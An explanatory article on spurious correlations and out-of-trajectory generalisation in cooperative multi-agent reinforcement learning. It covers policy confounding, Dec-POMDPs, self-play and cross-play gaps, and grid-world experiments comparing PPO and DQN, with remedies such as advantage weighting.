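# Spurious correlations and out-of-trajectory generalisation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

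## How agents learn to coordinate, and what lies off their usual trajectories

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, usually computer programs or simulated robots, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, all the agents receive the same reward, so each does well only if the team does. A team can reach a high score while depending on regularities that nobody meant to be part of the task, such as a partner always arriving from the left or a door always opening at the twentieth step. Such a regularity is a spurious correlation, a statistical link that held in the training data but does not reflect what causes the rewards. It can vanish when something pushes the team off its usual course, even though the rules of the environment stay the same. Out-of-trajectory generalisation is the ability to act well in situations that the environment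 always allowed but the trained agents rarely or never met.

### Policies, trajectories and networks

Reinforcement learning starts from a loop between one agent and its environment. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the agent keeps an internal state, a policy π turns that state into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before acting again. A reward, which is simply a number, scores each step. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

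J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The expectation in this formula is over the trajectories that π produces, so states that π never reaches don't affect J. Two policies that act identically in every state they reach therefore get the same score, even if only one of them would perform well in other states.

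For a small environment, a programmer can store the policy as a table with one entry per state. Larger environments need a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that takes in observations and outputs either a probability for each action or an estimate of each action's value. Training shifts the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Since all states share the same parameters, experience in one state alters behaviour in others, which lets a network act sensibly in states it has never encountered. This sharing also has a drawback. As Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point out in *Bad Habits*, a network can learn to ignore an input that makes no difference in the states the agent currently visits, whereas a table keeps every state separate.

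### Teams with partial views

Most work on cooperative teams uses a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step every agent picks an action on the strength of what it alone has seen. The combined actions change the state of the world, the team collects one shared reward, and each agent gets a new private observation, which may be noisy or incomplete. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model as a tuple, here with Ωᵢ for the observation sets:

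⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states, with a distribution b₀ from which the starting state comes.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** contains one action from each agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward the whole team receives.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it leads to.
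- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, and γ is the discount factor.

Agents usually do better with memory because none of them observes the state directly. An agent's local policy πᵢ therefore maps its history of its own actions and observations to its next action. The joint policy is the set of all local policies. Some researchers use reactive policies, which depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they suffice in some simpler problems.

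The number of possible policies grows very fast. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of five steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² joint policies. Learning algorithms cannot try them all, so they sample episodes and use the results to improve the policy. The learned policy therefore depends heavily on which episodes they sample.

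### Training together and meeting strangers

The simplest way to train a team is independent training, where each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats its partners as part of the environment. Amato explains that each agent's estimate of an action's value is then an average over whatever the other agents did during training when it took that action. The estimate therefore depends on the partners' habits, even though the agent may never observe a partner's action. Because the partners are also learning, these averages drift as training goes on.

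The most common arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and sometimes the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. The extra information helps the algorithm estimate how well the team's current policies perform. But centralised training, like independent training, gives the agents no experience of partners who behave differently from the ones they train with.

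Both arrangements normally count as self-play, in which researchers test agents with the same partners they trained with. For two agents, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines the self-play objective as finding the joint policy that maximises J(π¹, π²). Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If run A produced (π¹_A, π²_A) and run B produced (π¹_B, π²_B), the self-play score is J(π¹_A, π²_A) and the cross-play score is J(π¹_A, π²_B). The difference is the self-play/cross-play gap, which researchers often use to measure brittleness.

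Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten identical levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and earn one point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together can settle on, say, the fourth lever and score 1 every time. Two strangers have no way to tell the levers apart, so their expected score is 1/10. Each trained player already has an optimal policy for its own team, so further training cannot find a better lever.

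### Which experience the algorithm learns from

Algorithms differ in whether they can learn from old data. An on-policy method improves a policy using episodes that the policy has just generated. An off-policy method can use episodes from another policy, including earlier versions of the one in training, and it commonly stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples from them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that off-policy methods can reuse any experience, while using a replay buffer with an on-policy method would generally introduce a bias because the stored trajectories no longer match the current policy.

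Four algorithms recur in the research on brittle coordination. DQN (deep Q-network) is an off-policy method that trains a network on experience from a replay buffer to estimate the value of each action. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can move it. IPPO (independent PPO) applies PPO to a team by having each agent estimate only its own local value function, as in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) gives the team a centralised value function during training.

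The name "independent PPO" can mislead, since Amato notes that standard versions let all the agents share one network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), which introduced MAPPO, classes PPO as on-policy, while *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) places it on the border between on-policy and off-policy, because it makes a small number of updates from each batch before discarding it. The classification makes little difference to the range of states in the data, since PPO learns only from recent experience either way.

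### Why the range of visited states shrinks

Early in training, a policy acts almost at random and its trajectories vary widely. As returns improve, it puts more probability on the actions that have led to high returns. Suppose two agents act in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, episodes last 50 steps, and each agent picks its preferred action with probability 0.9 at every step. The probability that both agents take their preferred actions throughout an episode is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 episodes. At 0.99 the figure is 37 per cent, and at 0.999 it is 90 per cent, so nearly every episode follows the same trajectory.

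Suau and colleagues formalise this. Suppose that, in the states two policies both visit, the later policy uses only actions that the earlier one also used. Then the later policy visits no new states, and it visits fewer if it has dropped an action that was the only way into some region. In practice, a network that outputs probabilities seldom drops an action altogether, so the abandoned states still occur, but too rarely to have much effect on training.

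In a team, an agent's experience narrows when either the agent or a partner settles into a routine. What the agent encounters depends on what its partners do, so a partner's routine narrows the agent's experience even if the agent is still exploring.

On-policy methods are most exposed to this problem because their training data are only as varied as their current policy's behaviour. Suau and colleagues add that a network that keeps training on the same few trajectories may forget that some input mattered under earlier policies. A replay buffer slows the process by mixing in older, more varied episodes, but it usually discards its oldest entries when full. If the buffer holds only the last tenth of a training run and the policy converged before then, those varied episodes will be gone by the end of training.

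### Mutual information

When the trajectories are few, many features of the environment rise and fall together, and it becomes hard to say which of them a policy depends on. A common measure of how closely two quantities go together is mutual information. For variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, describe it as the average amount of information that one variable conveys about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

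Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and presses the left button for heads and the right button for tails. Only two combinations of coin and button occur, each with probability ½, and each contributes ½ × log₂(½ / (½ × ½)) = ½ bit. The mutual information is therefore one bit, and anyone who sees which button was pressed knows how the coin landed. If the agent instead presses at random, all four combinations have probability ¼, every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and the mutual information is zero. If it presses the matching button nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

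If the room also has a lamp that happens to be lit throughout training exactly when the coin shows heads, the button shares one bit with the coin and one bit with the lamp, so mutual information can't show which of them the agent uses. Conditional mutual information, which measures what X adds about Y once a third variable is known, doesn't help either, because once the coin or the lamp is known, the other adds nothing about the button. The only way to find out is to break the link between them, for instance by lighting the lamp on tails and watching which button the agent presses.

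### The robot that fetched the wrong thing

Suau and colleagues use the example of an office robot to distinguish out-of-trajectory generalisation from the wider problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, which covers any conditions that differ from training. The robot has learned to fetch coffee from the coffee machine and copies from the printer. It can reach the coffee machine by a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, and it normally takes the corridor when sent for coffee. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and returns with a copy of a paper instead of coffee.

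During training, the robot was in the printer room only when it had an order for copies, so it could infer the order from the room. The robot's own preference for the corridor had produced this correlation, an effect that Suau and colleagues call policy confounding. Nothing about coffee, copies or the office layout was new. They illustrate the wider problem with requests to cross a wet floor or fetch a glass of water, which would expose the robot to conditions or rewards absent from training.

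The distinction is not perfectly sharp, as Suau and colleagues concede, because blocking a corridor itself changes the environment. They argue that the block only forces the agent to take a route that was open all along. The same distinction can be applied to teams in a Dec-POMDP. If the transition, reward and observation functions are unchanged and the team is merely in a state it seldom visits, the test is out-of-trajectory. An unfamiliar partner can also put an agent in such a state. From the agent's point of view the world now responds differently, but only the partner's policy has changed.

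### Three explanations of brittle coordination

When a well-trained team fails off its usual course, or its members fail with strangers, there are three main candidate explanations.

A policy relies on a spurious cue when it has tied its actions to something that accompanied success in training without causing it, such as a timer, a position or a partner's habitual move. The cue becomes misleading off the usual trajectory, and the agent makes systematic mistakes.

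*Narrow state coverage* means that the agent encountered too few of the possible states during training, so its network has learned little or nothing about the rest. The agent may act aimlessly in those states, and this failure can occur without a misleading cue or a disagreement with a partner.

Incompatible conventions arise when a task has several equally good ways to coordinate and different teams settle on different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn arbitrarily to swerve left or right, and crash half the time when they meet robots from other training runs.

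Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, similarly distinguish policies that are optimal but brittle from conventions that truly clash. They also note that cross-play can be poor simply because training runs were unstable or got stuck on a mediocre solution. A tester has to rule this out before attributing a gap to brittleness or clashing conventions.

These three causes of failure can occur together. The office robot could treat being in the printer room as an order for copies only because it had never gone there on a coffee errand, so narrow training coverage let it rely on a spurious cue. Similarly, a partner with a different convention may lead an agent into unfamiliar states, where it may fail both because it lacks practice and because the two agents' conventions differ. A drop in score could result from any of the three causes.

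Problems with spurious cues, coverage and conventions call for different tests, usually on frozen policies, with learning switched off. To find a spurious cue, the tester changes the cue while holding fixed everything that bears on the task, and checks whether the action changes with it. For coverage, the natural test is to retrain from a wider range of states with the same partners and see how much of the failure goes away. To test conventions, the tester pairs agents from separate runs in situations that both already handle well with their own partners. The coverage test cannot always distinguish poor coverage from a spurious cue. Starting the robot in the printer room on coffee errands would give it practice there, but it would also break the link between the room and the copies, so an improvement would not show which problem had caused the failure.

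## Theory: how a policy creates the correlations it then relies on

The office robot went wrong because its own choice of routes had made the printer room a reliable sign of an order for copies. Suau and colleagues build a general theory from cases like this. They ask what information an agent needs to act well anywhere in its environment, and how much of it the agent can ignore while it follows one routine. When something disturbs that routine, the agent will lack the information it ignored.

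### A signal the agent can afford to forget

Their main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. At the starting cell the agent sees a signal, either green or purple. It then has to travel to the far end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns +1, reaching the other one costs 1, and every step costs 0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, though it can remember past observations. (The ice that gives the maze its name appears only in tests, and the theory does not need it.)

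The agent can reach the matching goal every time without remembering the signal all the way. Suppose it has learned to go up immediately on green and down immediately on purple, and to take the shortest path from there. If it is in the upper part of the maze, it must have seen green, so it can choose its remaining moves from its location alone.

This works only if the green path and the purple path share no cells after the start. The maze has other shortest paths, and if an agent's two paths overlap, it still needs the signal at the cell where they split. Both kinds of agent earn the same return, so the training score doesn't show which kind the algorithm has produced.

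### What the agent needs to know

In the theory, a state s is a list of variables. Because the signal disappears from view in the T-Maze, the state there is the whole history of locations, signals and actions. A *state representation* Φ keeps some of these variables and discards the rest. States with the same values for the kept variables form an equivalence class, and an agent that uses Φ treats them as the same state.

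A representation is *Markov* if the kept variables settle everything that matters for the future. For all states s and s′ and every action a, it must satisfy

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)  and  Σ T(s″ | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a),

where the sum runs over every state s″ in the same class as s′. The left-hand equation requires all states in a class to give the same reward for the same action. The right-hand one requires them to lead to the same classes with the same probabilities. An agent with a Markov representation loses nothing by ignoring the discarded variables.

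A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any variable would break one of the equations. The full history in the T-Maze is Markov but far from minimal, since past actions and locations add nothing once the agent knows where it is and what the signal was. The current location and the original signal together are minimal. The signal is needed because an agent at the green goal that doesn't know it can't tell whether it is about to earn +1 or −1.

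These conditions cover every state, including those a trained agent never enters. Suau and colleagues define a weaker version, in which the equations only have to hold for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there. A representation that passes this weaker test is *π-Markov*, and it is *π-minimal* if removing any variable would make it fail. They prove that a π-Markov representation never has to contain more variables than a minimal representation under the original conditions, and can sometimes contain fewer. In the extreme case, the policy makes the agent stand still, so the agent always gets the same reward in the same cell, and a representation with no variables predicts everything correctly.

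The T-Maze matters to the argument because its optimal policy lets the agent predict reward from fewer variables, which would be of little concern if only useless policies did so. An agent that has been moving at random needs both its location and the signal to predict the reward at step 8. Under the optimal policy with separate paths, the signal determines the first action and the first action determines every later location, so the location at step 8 is enough. Location alone is therefore π-minimal from the first step onward.

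### Conditioning and intervening

Location predicts the reward in this case without determining it. Suau and colleagues make this distinction exact with the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the operator with the example of scurvy among sailors. The conditional probability P(healthy | fruit) is the probability that a sailor who happened to eat fruit was healthy. The interventional probability P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability that a sailor would be healthy if every sailor had to eat fruit. The two can differ if a third factor, called a *confounder*, influenced both what sailors ate and how healthy they were.

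The arithmetic is short. For a hidden confounder U that affects both the action and the reward, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s).

The observed average and the average under intervention differ only in their weights. The first weights each value of U by how often it occurs when the action is taken, and the second by how often it occurs overall. Their example is a doctor who prescribes aggressive treatment when a patient seems gravely ill. Gravely ill patients do badly anyway, so the records can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

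The same shift happens in the T-Maze, where the signal is the hidden quantity. Under the optimal policy, the agent reaches the green goal only when the signal was green, so the reward there is always +1. If an experimenter instead places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 in some episodes and −1 in others.

The definition of policy confounding generalises this comparison. Write R_π and Pr_π for rewards and probabilities in the states that π visits. Then π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

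R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)  or  Pr_π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr_π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

Here do(Φ(s)) means setting the kept variables to their values in s and considering every state that shares those values, whether or not π ever visits it. This is stricter than the usual reading of the do-operator, because Suau and colleagues require the equality to hold in each of those states. An ordinary interventional average could be correct even if errors in some states cancelled errors in others.

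The policy is a confounder because it influences both what the agent observes now and what it observes next. In the doctor example, the confounder is the patient's condition, which is external to the decision-maker, whereas in the T-Maze it comes from the agent's own behaviour.

### Why dropping a needed variable implies confounding

Theorem 1 connects the definition to the savings described earlier. Let Φ* be a minimal representation, and let Φ_π be a π-Markov representation for some policy π. If Φ_π keeps a proper subset of the variables in Φ* in some state, then π confounds Φ_π.

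The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Φ_π leaves out a variable that Φ* contains, but π does not confound Φ_π. Then the reward given the kept variables is the same in every state that shares them, whether or not π visits it, which is the first Markov condition. The same reasoning applied to the transition probabilities gives the second. Φ_π is therefore Markov everywhere, not only along π's usual trajectories. But Φ* is minimal, so removing any of its variables would leave a representation that is not Markov. This is a contradiction, so π must confound Φ_π.

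The argument is brief because it follows mostly from the definitions, in particular because do(Φ(s)) covers unvisited states. The theorem is still useful, since it applies to any environment that fits the framework. If an agent's policy lets it do without a variable that the task in general requires, its shortened representation gives a wrong prediction in at least one state. The theorem does not establish how likely the agent is to reach that state, or whether training will lead a network to the shortened representation at all.

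### Relying on something irrelevant

The T-Maze agent discards information it should keep, whereas the agent in a second example, "Watch the Time", starts using information irrelevant to its task. This agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a goal worth +1 and loses 0.1 each time it steps on a pink cell. It sees its location and the current time step, but needs only its location.

Suppose the moves and the policy are both deterministic. The agent is then in the same cell at step 4 of every episode, and likewise for every other step. The time step alone predicts every reward and transition, so it is a π-Markov representation, and an open-loop policy, which depends only on the time step, can be optimal. If the agent moved randomly, the time step would predict very little, because the agent could be in any of many cells at step 10.

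Theorem 1 does not cover this case. The minimal representation contains only the location, and the agent has replaced the location with the time step, so its representation is not a subset of the minimal one. Suau and colleagues state in a separate proposition that a π-minimal representation can contain variables that appear in no minimal representation. The definition of confounding still applies, because setting the clock to 10 does not determine the agent's cell, and so does not determine its reward.

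The difference matters if something holds the agent in place for one turn. An agent that reads its location carries on along its route, but one that reads the clock makes every later move one cell too early and may turn into a wall or onto a pink cell. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) recounts that open-loop policies also solved many maps of a team benchmark based on the video game StarCraft.

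### From one agent to a team

All of these results concern a single agent. The extension to teams that follows is an inference from the definitions, and Suau and colleagues do not prove it.

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, supply the formal link. They take one agent i, hold the policies of all the others fixed, and show that agent i then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a hidden state. The hidden state consists of the state of the world, s, and the histories of the other agents, h₋ᵢ. Its transition probabilities are

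T̄ᵢ(s′, h′₋ᵢ | s, h₋ᵢ, aᵢ) = Pr(o₋ᵢ | **a**, s′) × T(s′ | s, **a**) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ and o₋ᵢ are the other agents' actions and observations, and h′₋ᵢ is h₋ᵢ with both added. The observation and transition probabilities come from the rules of the environment. The last factor, π₋ᵢ, is the partners' policies. Agent i experiences only the product, so a habit of its partners and a rule of the world can look exactly alike to it.

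In an invented example, two agents, Alice and Bob, both see a signal that is green or purple with equal probability. Alice takes the upper lane on green and the lower lane on purple. Bob later chooses between a green door and a purple door, and the team earns +1 if the door matches the signal and −1 if it doesn't. Bob can see which lane Alice is in, so he can either remember the signal or forget it and infer it from her lane. Both policies earn +1 in every training episode.

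Now suppose that something pushes Alice into the wrong lane with probability q, after training has finished. If Bob remembers the signal, the team still earns +1. If Bob reads the lane, the door is right with probability 1 − q and wrong with probability q, so the expected reward is

(1 − q)(+1) + q(−1) = 1 − 2q.

At q = 0.2 this is 0.6. At q = 0.5 it is 0, the same as choosing a door at random, because the lane gives no information about the signal. The do-operator also gives 0, because if an experimenter places Alice in the upper lane regardless of the signal, the green door is right half the time. For q above 0.5, Bob would do better to choose at random.

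Bob's own policy did not create the correlation between lane and signal. If Alice's policy is treated as a fixed part of Bob's environment, nothing Bob does can produce an episode with a green signal and Alice in the lower lane, so the correlation is as reliable as a physical law. Its dependence on behaviour appears only when the rules of the Dec-POMDP are held fixed and both policies can vary. In a team, therefore, the confounder is the joint policy, and the intervention has to cover every state that the rules allow, including those that only a change in a partner's behaviour could produce.

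Bob therefore can't uncover the problem by exploring alone. Because Bob doesn't control Alice's lane, trying both doors in every episode would teach Bob only that the door matching the lane is always rewarded. By contrast, a single agent in the T-Maze could enter the wrong half of the maze and lose a point there.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion by studying beliefs. The same history can support different beliefs about hidden facts, depending on the policy that an agent's partners were following. The paper illustrates this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players learn about their own cards from their partners' hints. If a partner reveals that a card is green, the card is green whatever the partner's habits. If the two players have also agreed to reveal a colour only when the card is playable, the hint implies that the card is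 playable, but only while both keep to the agreement. In the lane example, if Bob has forgotten the signal and sees Alice in the upper lane, he should be certain of green if she follows the usual policy, but should put the chance of green at one half if she chooses lanes at random.

### Is a reliable cue really spurious?

If Alice never changes lanes by accident and the team always has the same members, reading the lane is optimal, and Bob doesn't have to rely on memory. One could therefore object to calling the lane a spurious cue.

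Suau and colleagues grant part of the point themselves, since they write that simple habits can be an advantage when memory, computing power or data are short. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, make a much stronger case for letting the environment do an agent's remembering. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other particular observation came before it. Their everyday example is a reader who folds the corner of a page: the folded corner shows that the reader has seen that page unfolded. They prove that a history H containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without any loss of information about what comes next, so that

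I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′),

where H′ is the shortened history.

Their experiments also suggest this. Agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without the shortest path visible on the floor. A linear learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The agents received no reward for following the path itself, but they learned to use it because it helped them reach the goal.

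Like the folded corner, Alice's lane lets Bob recover a past observation by looking. But Martin and colleagues treat artifacts as a property of the environment, and their theorem needs the link to the past to hold with probability 1. A path painted on the floor is still there after something pushes the agent off it, and can even guide the agent back, whereas Alice's lane reveals the signal only while she behaves as usual. At q = 0.2, her lane gives the right colour with probability 0.8, so the theorem no longer applies. Martin and colleagues leave open what can be proved about clues that are only partly reliable.

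How much Bob stands to lose by reading the lane depends on how good his memory is. Suppose he misremembers the colour with probability m. Relying on memory then earns 1 − 2m, so reading the lane is better whenever q is smaller than m. With a 5 per cent chance of misremembering and a 1 per cent chance of a push, memory earns 0.90 and the lane earns 0.98, so a designer who knew those figures would want Bob to watch Alice.

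So the objection shows that the correlation can be harmless, but not that it isn't spurious. Under the definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on what would happen under intervention, regardless of how often interventions occur. A cue can be spurious, optimal and harmless as long as q stays at zero. But the training score can't show that q will stay at zero where the team operates, because reading the lane and remembering the signal score the same in training.

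The main theorem of *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) applies to agents that keep their regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, within a bound across a large set of shifts in the process that generates their data. It shows that any such agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. A team that will never face such shifts does not need the causal model, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will learn one.

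The objection is even stronger if Bob never saw the signal. Then Alice's lane is his only source of information, and for any q below one half, no policy for choosing doors beats reading it. The correlation still depends on Alice's policy, but it would be more natural to say that Alice is communicating. Hu and colleagues likewise accept that reasoning about a partner's behaviour improves performance in many settings. In the original example, the lane is a poor choice because Bob had the signal and did not use it.

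### When training produces the reliance

Theorem 1 concerns representations that a routine permits. Suau and colleagues argue that a trained agent ends up with one only if it uses function approximation, its training data covers a narrow range, and its policy has stopped changing.

Function approximation lets an agent drop an input while it is still learning. Some tabular methods also merge states, but normally before the agent learns its policy, and so before the policy can distort anything.

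When training data are narrow, an agent can ignore an input it needs elsewhere without losing return. A Markov representation would prevent this, but computing one is usually intractable, so most algorithms only seek a high expected return on the trajectories they sample. In the lane example, suppose that during training Alice picks a lane at random in one episode out of ten. Half of those picks are wrong, so q is 0.05, and reading the lane earns 0.9 on average, while remembering earns 1. This advantage of 0.1 per episode shrinks towards zero as Alice explores less.

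While a policy is still changing, the correlations it produces change too, so a network is unlikely to come to depend on them. The danger comes once the policy has settled. Suau and colleagues add that an agent that picks up a spurious correlation before then may stop improving altogether.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) quantifies this process in a corridor with locations 0 to 6. The agent starts at location 2 and must fetch a key from the near end, then open a door at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving at the door with the key, 0 for arriving without it, and −0.01 for each step. Suppose the agent's representation contains only its location, not whether it has the key. The table gives the probability that an agent at location 6 has the key, for policies that choose the best action with increasing probability. The last two columns give the *advantage* of moving right towards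 the door, which is the value of that action minus the average value of being at location 6.

| Probability of best action | Probability of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with key | Advantage of moving right without key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
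| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With two possible actions, a probability of 0.5 means the agent moves at random. Even then, when the agent is at location 6, it has the key five times out of six, presumably because the fixed start is close to the key. So part of the correlation comes from the layout, and the policy strengthens it until there are almost no exceptions.

The advantage columns show a partial remedy. Many algorithms that adjust a policy directly can weight each sampled action either by its raw value, Q, or by its advantage, A. Moving right at location 6 has a raw value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, in every row. An update based on raw values therefore reinforces the common success at full strength and learns nothing from the rare failure, since a weight of zero leaves the policy as it was. Suau proves that, for any representation Φ,

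A(s, a) = [1 − P_π(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where Q̃ is the average value of all the other state-action pairs that look the same under Φ. The first bracket is close to zero for a pair that turns up almost every time and close to one for a rare pair. Common successes thus have less and less effect on the policy, while a rare failure has nearly its full effect.

This remedy has limits, several of which Suau sets out. Subtracting the average leaves the exact gradient unchanged, so it helps only because real updates use small samples. The proof assumes discrete states and actions, and Q-values based on the full state. Many versions of PPO also rescale the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect. Suau does not guarantee that an agent trained on advantages will learn a causal representation.

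A rare failure can have a large effect only if it sometimes happens, and in a team it may never happen. In the lane example, once Alice has settled on a lane for each colour and nothing pushes Alice out of it, a green signal with Alice in the lower lane has probability zero. Reweighting Bob's samples cannot help, because none of them include this case. Training has to put Alice in the other lane at least occasionally.

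## Experiments that move a single trained agent off its usual path

An experimenter can carry out the intervention that the theory defines by putting a trained agent somewhere its own policy would not have taken it and observing what it does. With only one agent, a partner's behaviour cannot explain the result. Suau and colleagues ran the simplest experiments of this kind, in grid worlds small enough to inspect cell by cell.

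### Three grid worlds

In each environment, the agent trains in one version and is periodically tested in an altered one. The altered Frozen T-Maze has a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one, and vice versa, so the agent ends up in the half of the maze that it normally enters only after the other signal.

Key2Door uses the corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other, but here the agent sees only its location and has to remember whether it has collected the key. Training episodes always start at the key's end. In the test, the agent starts in the second-to-last cell without the key.

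In the third environment, Diversion, the agent observes the full state as eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row. The best route stays in the top row, so an agent on that route can ignore the row digit. The test version has a diversion sign that forces the agent into the bottom row.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and DQN and averaged the results over ten random seeds. With PPO, the test score in all three environments first rose along with the training score, then fell as the agent committed to one route, while the training score stayed high. DQN reached the best possible score in both versions and kept it long after its policy had settled.

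Both scores come from the same network, so the displacement causes the gap between them. DQN's results show that the altered versions are still solvable. PPO's test score rose before it fell, so its networks could at one point handle the displaced positions and lost that ability through further training.

The scores don't show what the PPO agents had learned to rely on. To find out, Suau and colleagues changed the signal from green to purple in the agent's record of its last ten observations in the T-Maze, left everything else the same, and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed. Before training, they hardly changed. After 10,000 steps, changing the signal had a large effect in the upper right of the maze, close to the goals. That effect then weakened and was gone by 100,000 steps, while the effect at the starting cell had grown. Near the goals, the trained agent was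 therefore choosing its actions from other parts of its observations, which is direct evidence that it relied on a spurious cue in the T-Maze.

The Key2Door test is harder to interpret because the agent starts beside the door with no earlier locations in its memory. This combination cannot occur in training, whatever route the agent takes, so the unfamiliar input could cause part of the failure. In the version Suau used in 2025, the agent can see whether it has the key, which removes this problem.

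Suau and colleagues designed all three environments to expose the problem, and they leave open how often it arises in realistic settings.

### Older experience and random actions

DQN's success depended on the size of its replay buffer. In the T-Maze, its test score held up when the buffer stored 100,000 steps and declined when it stored only the latest 10,000. DQN explored less and less until step 20,000, then stopped exploring. By step 30,000, the smaller buffer therefore contained no exploratory steps, and from then on DQN learned from much the same narrow data as PPO.

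Even with a buffer of only 10,000 steps, DQN passed the T-Maze test if it kept exploring, taking a random action 10 per cent of the time. PPO's exploration is harder to hold at a fixed rate, so Suau and colleagues had the environment replace 20 per cent of its actions with random ones. PPO's test score then stopped falling. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Suau's later figures for the corridor suggest why. If an agent has two possible moves and 20 per cent of its moves are replaced with random ones, it still makes its preferred move 90 per cent of the time, because half of the random moves match its preference. At that rate, an agent near the door has the key 99.9 per cent of the time. A few random moves can take the T-Maze agent into the wrong half of the maze, but to get near the door without the key, the corridor agent would have to move several cells against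 its preference.

More noise would eventually produce such cases, but Suau and colleagues point out that too much noise changes which policy is best. For example, an agent that often moves at random should keep well away from a cliff edge, even if the shortest path runs along it. In safety-critical applications, random moves may be unacceptable.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Suau's 2025 remedy, training on advantages instead of raw Q-values, makes better use of the rare cases already in the data. The identity behind it follows in a few steps. The baseline that the advantage subtracts is the average value of all the state-action pairs that look the same under the representation Φ:

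V(Φ(s)) = Σ P(s′, a′ | Φ(s)) Q(s′, a′).

One of the pairs in this sum is (s, a) itself. Write P for its probability and Q for its value. The other pairs have a total probability of 1 − P and an average value of Q̃, so together they contribute (1 − P)Q̃. Subtracting the baseline from Q gives

A(s, a) = Q − PQ − (1 − P)Q̃ = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

In the corridor, an agent that moves at random has the key at location 6 with probability 0.832 and moves right half the time, so the pair "has the key, moves right" has P = 0.416. That pair has a value of 1, and the other three pairs have an average value of 0.477. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

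Suau tested this in the same three worlds, again over ten seeds, with PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on raw Q-values did well only in the training versions. REINFORCE gave similar results.

This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. Suau attributes that failure to normalisation, a step in most versions of PPO that subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. When Suau switched normalisation on, the agents failed the Key2Door test.

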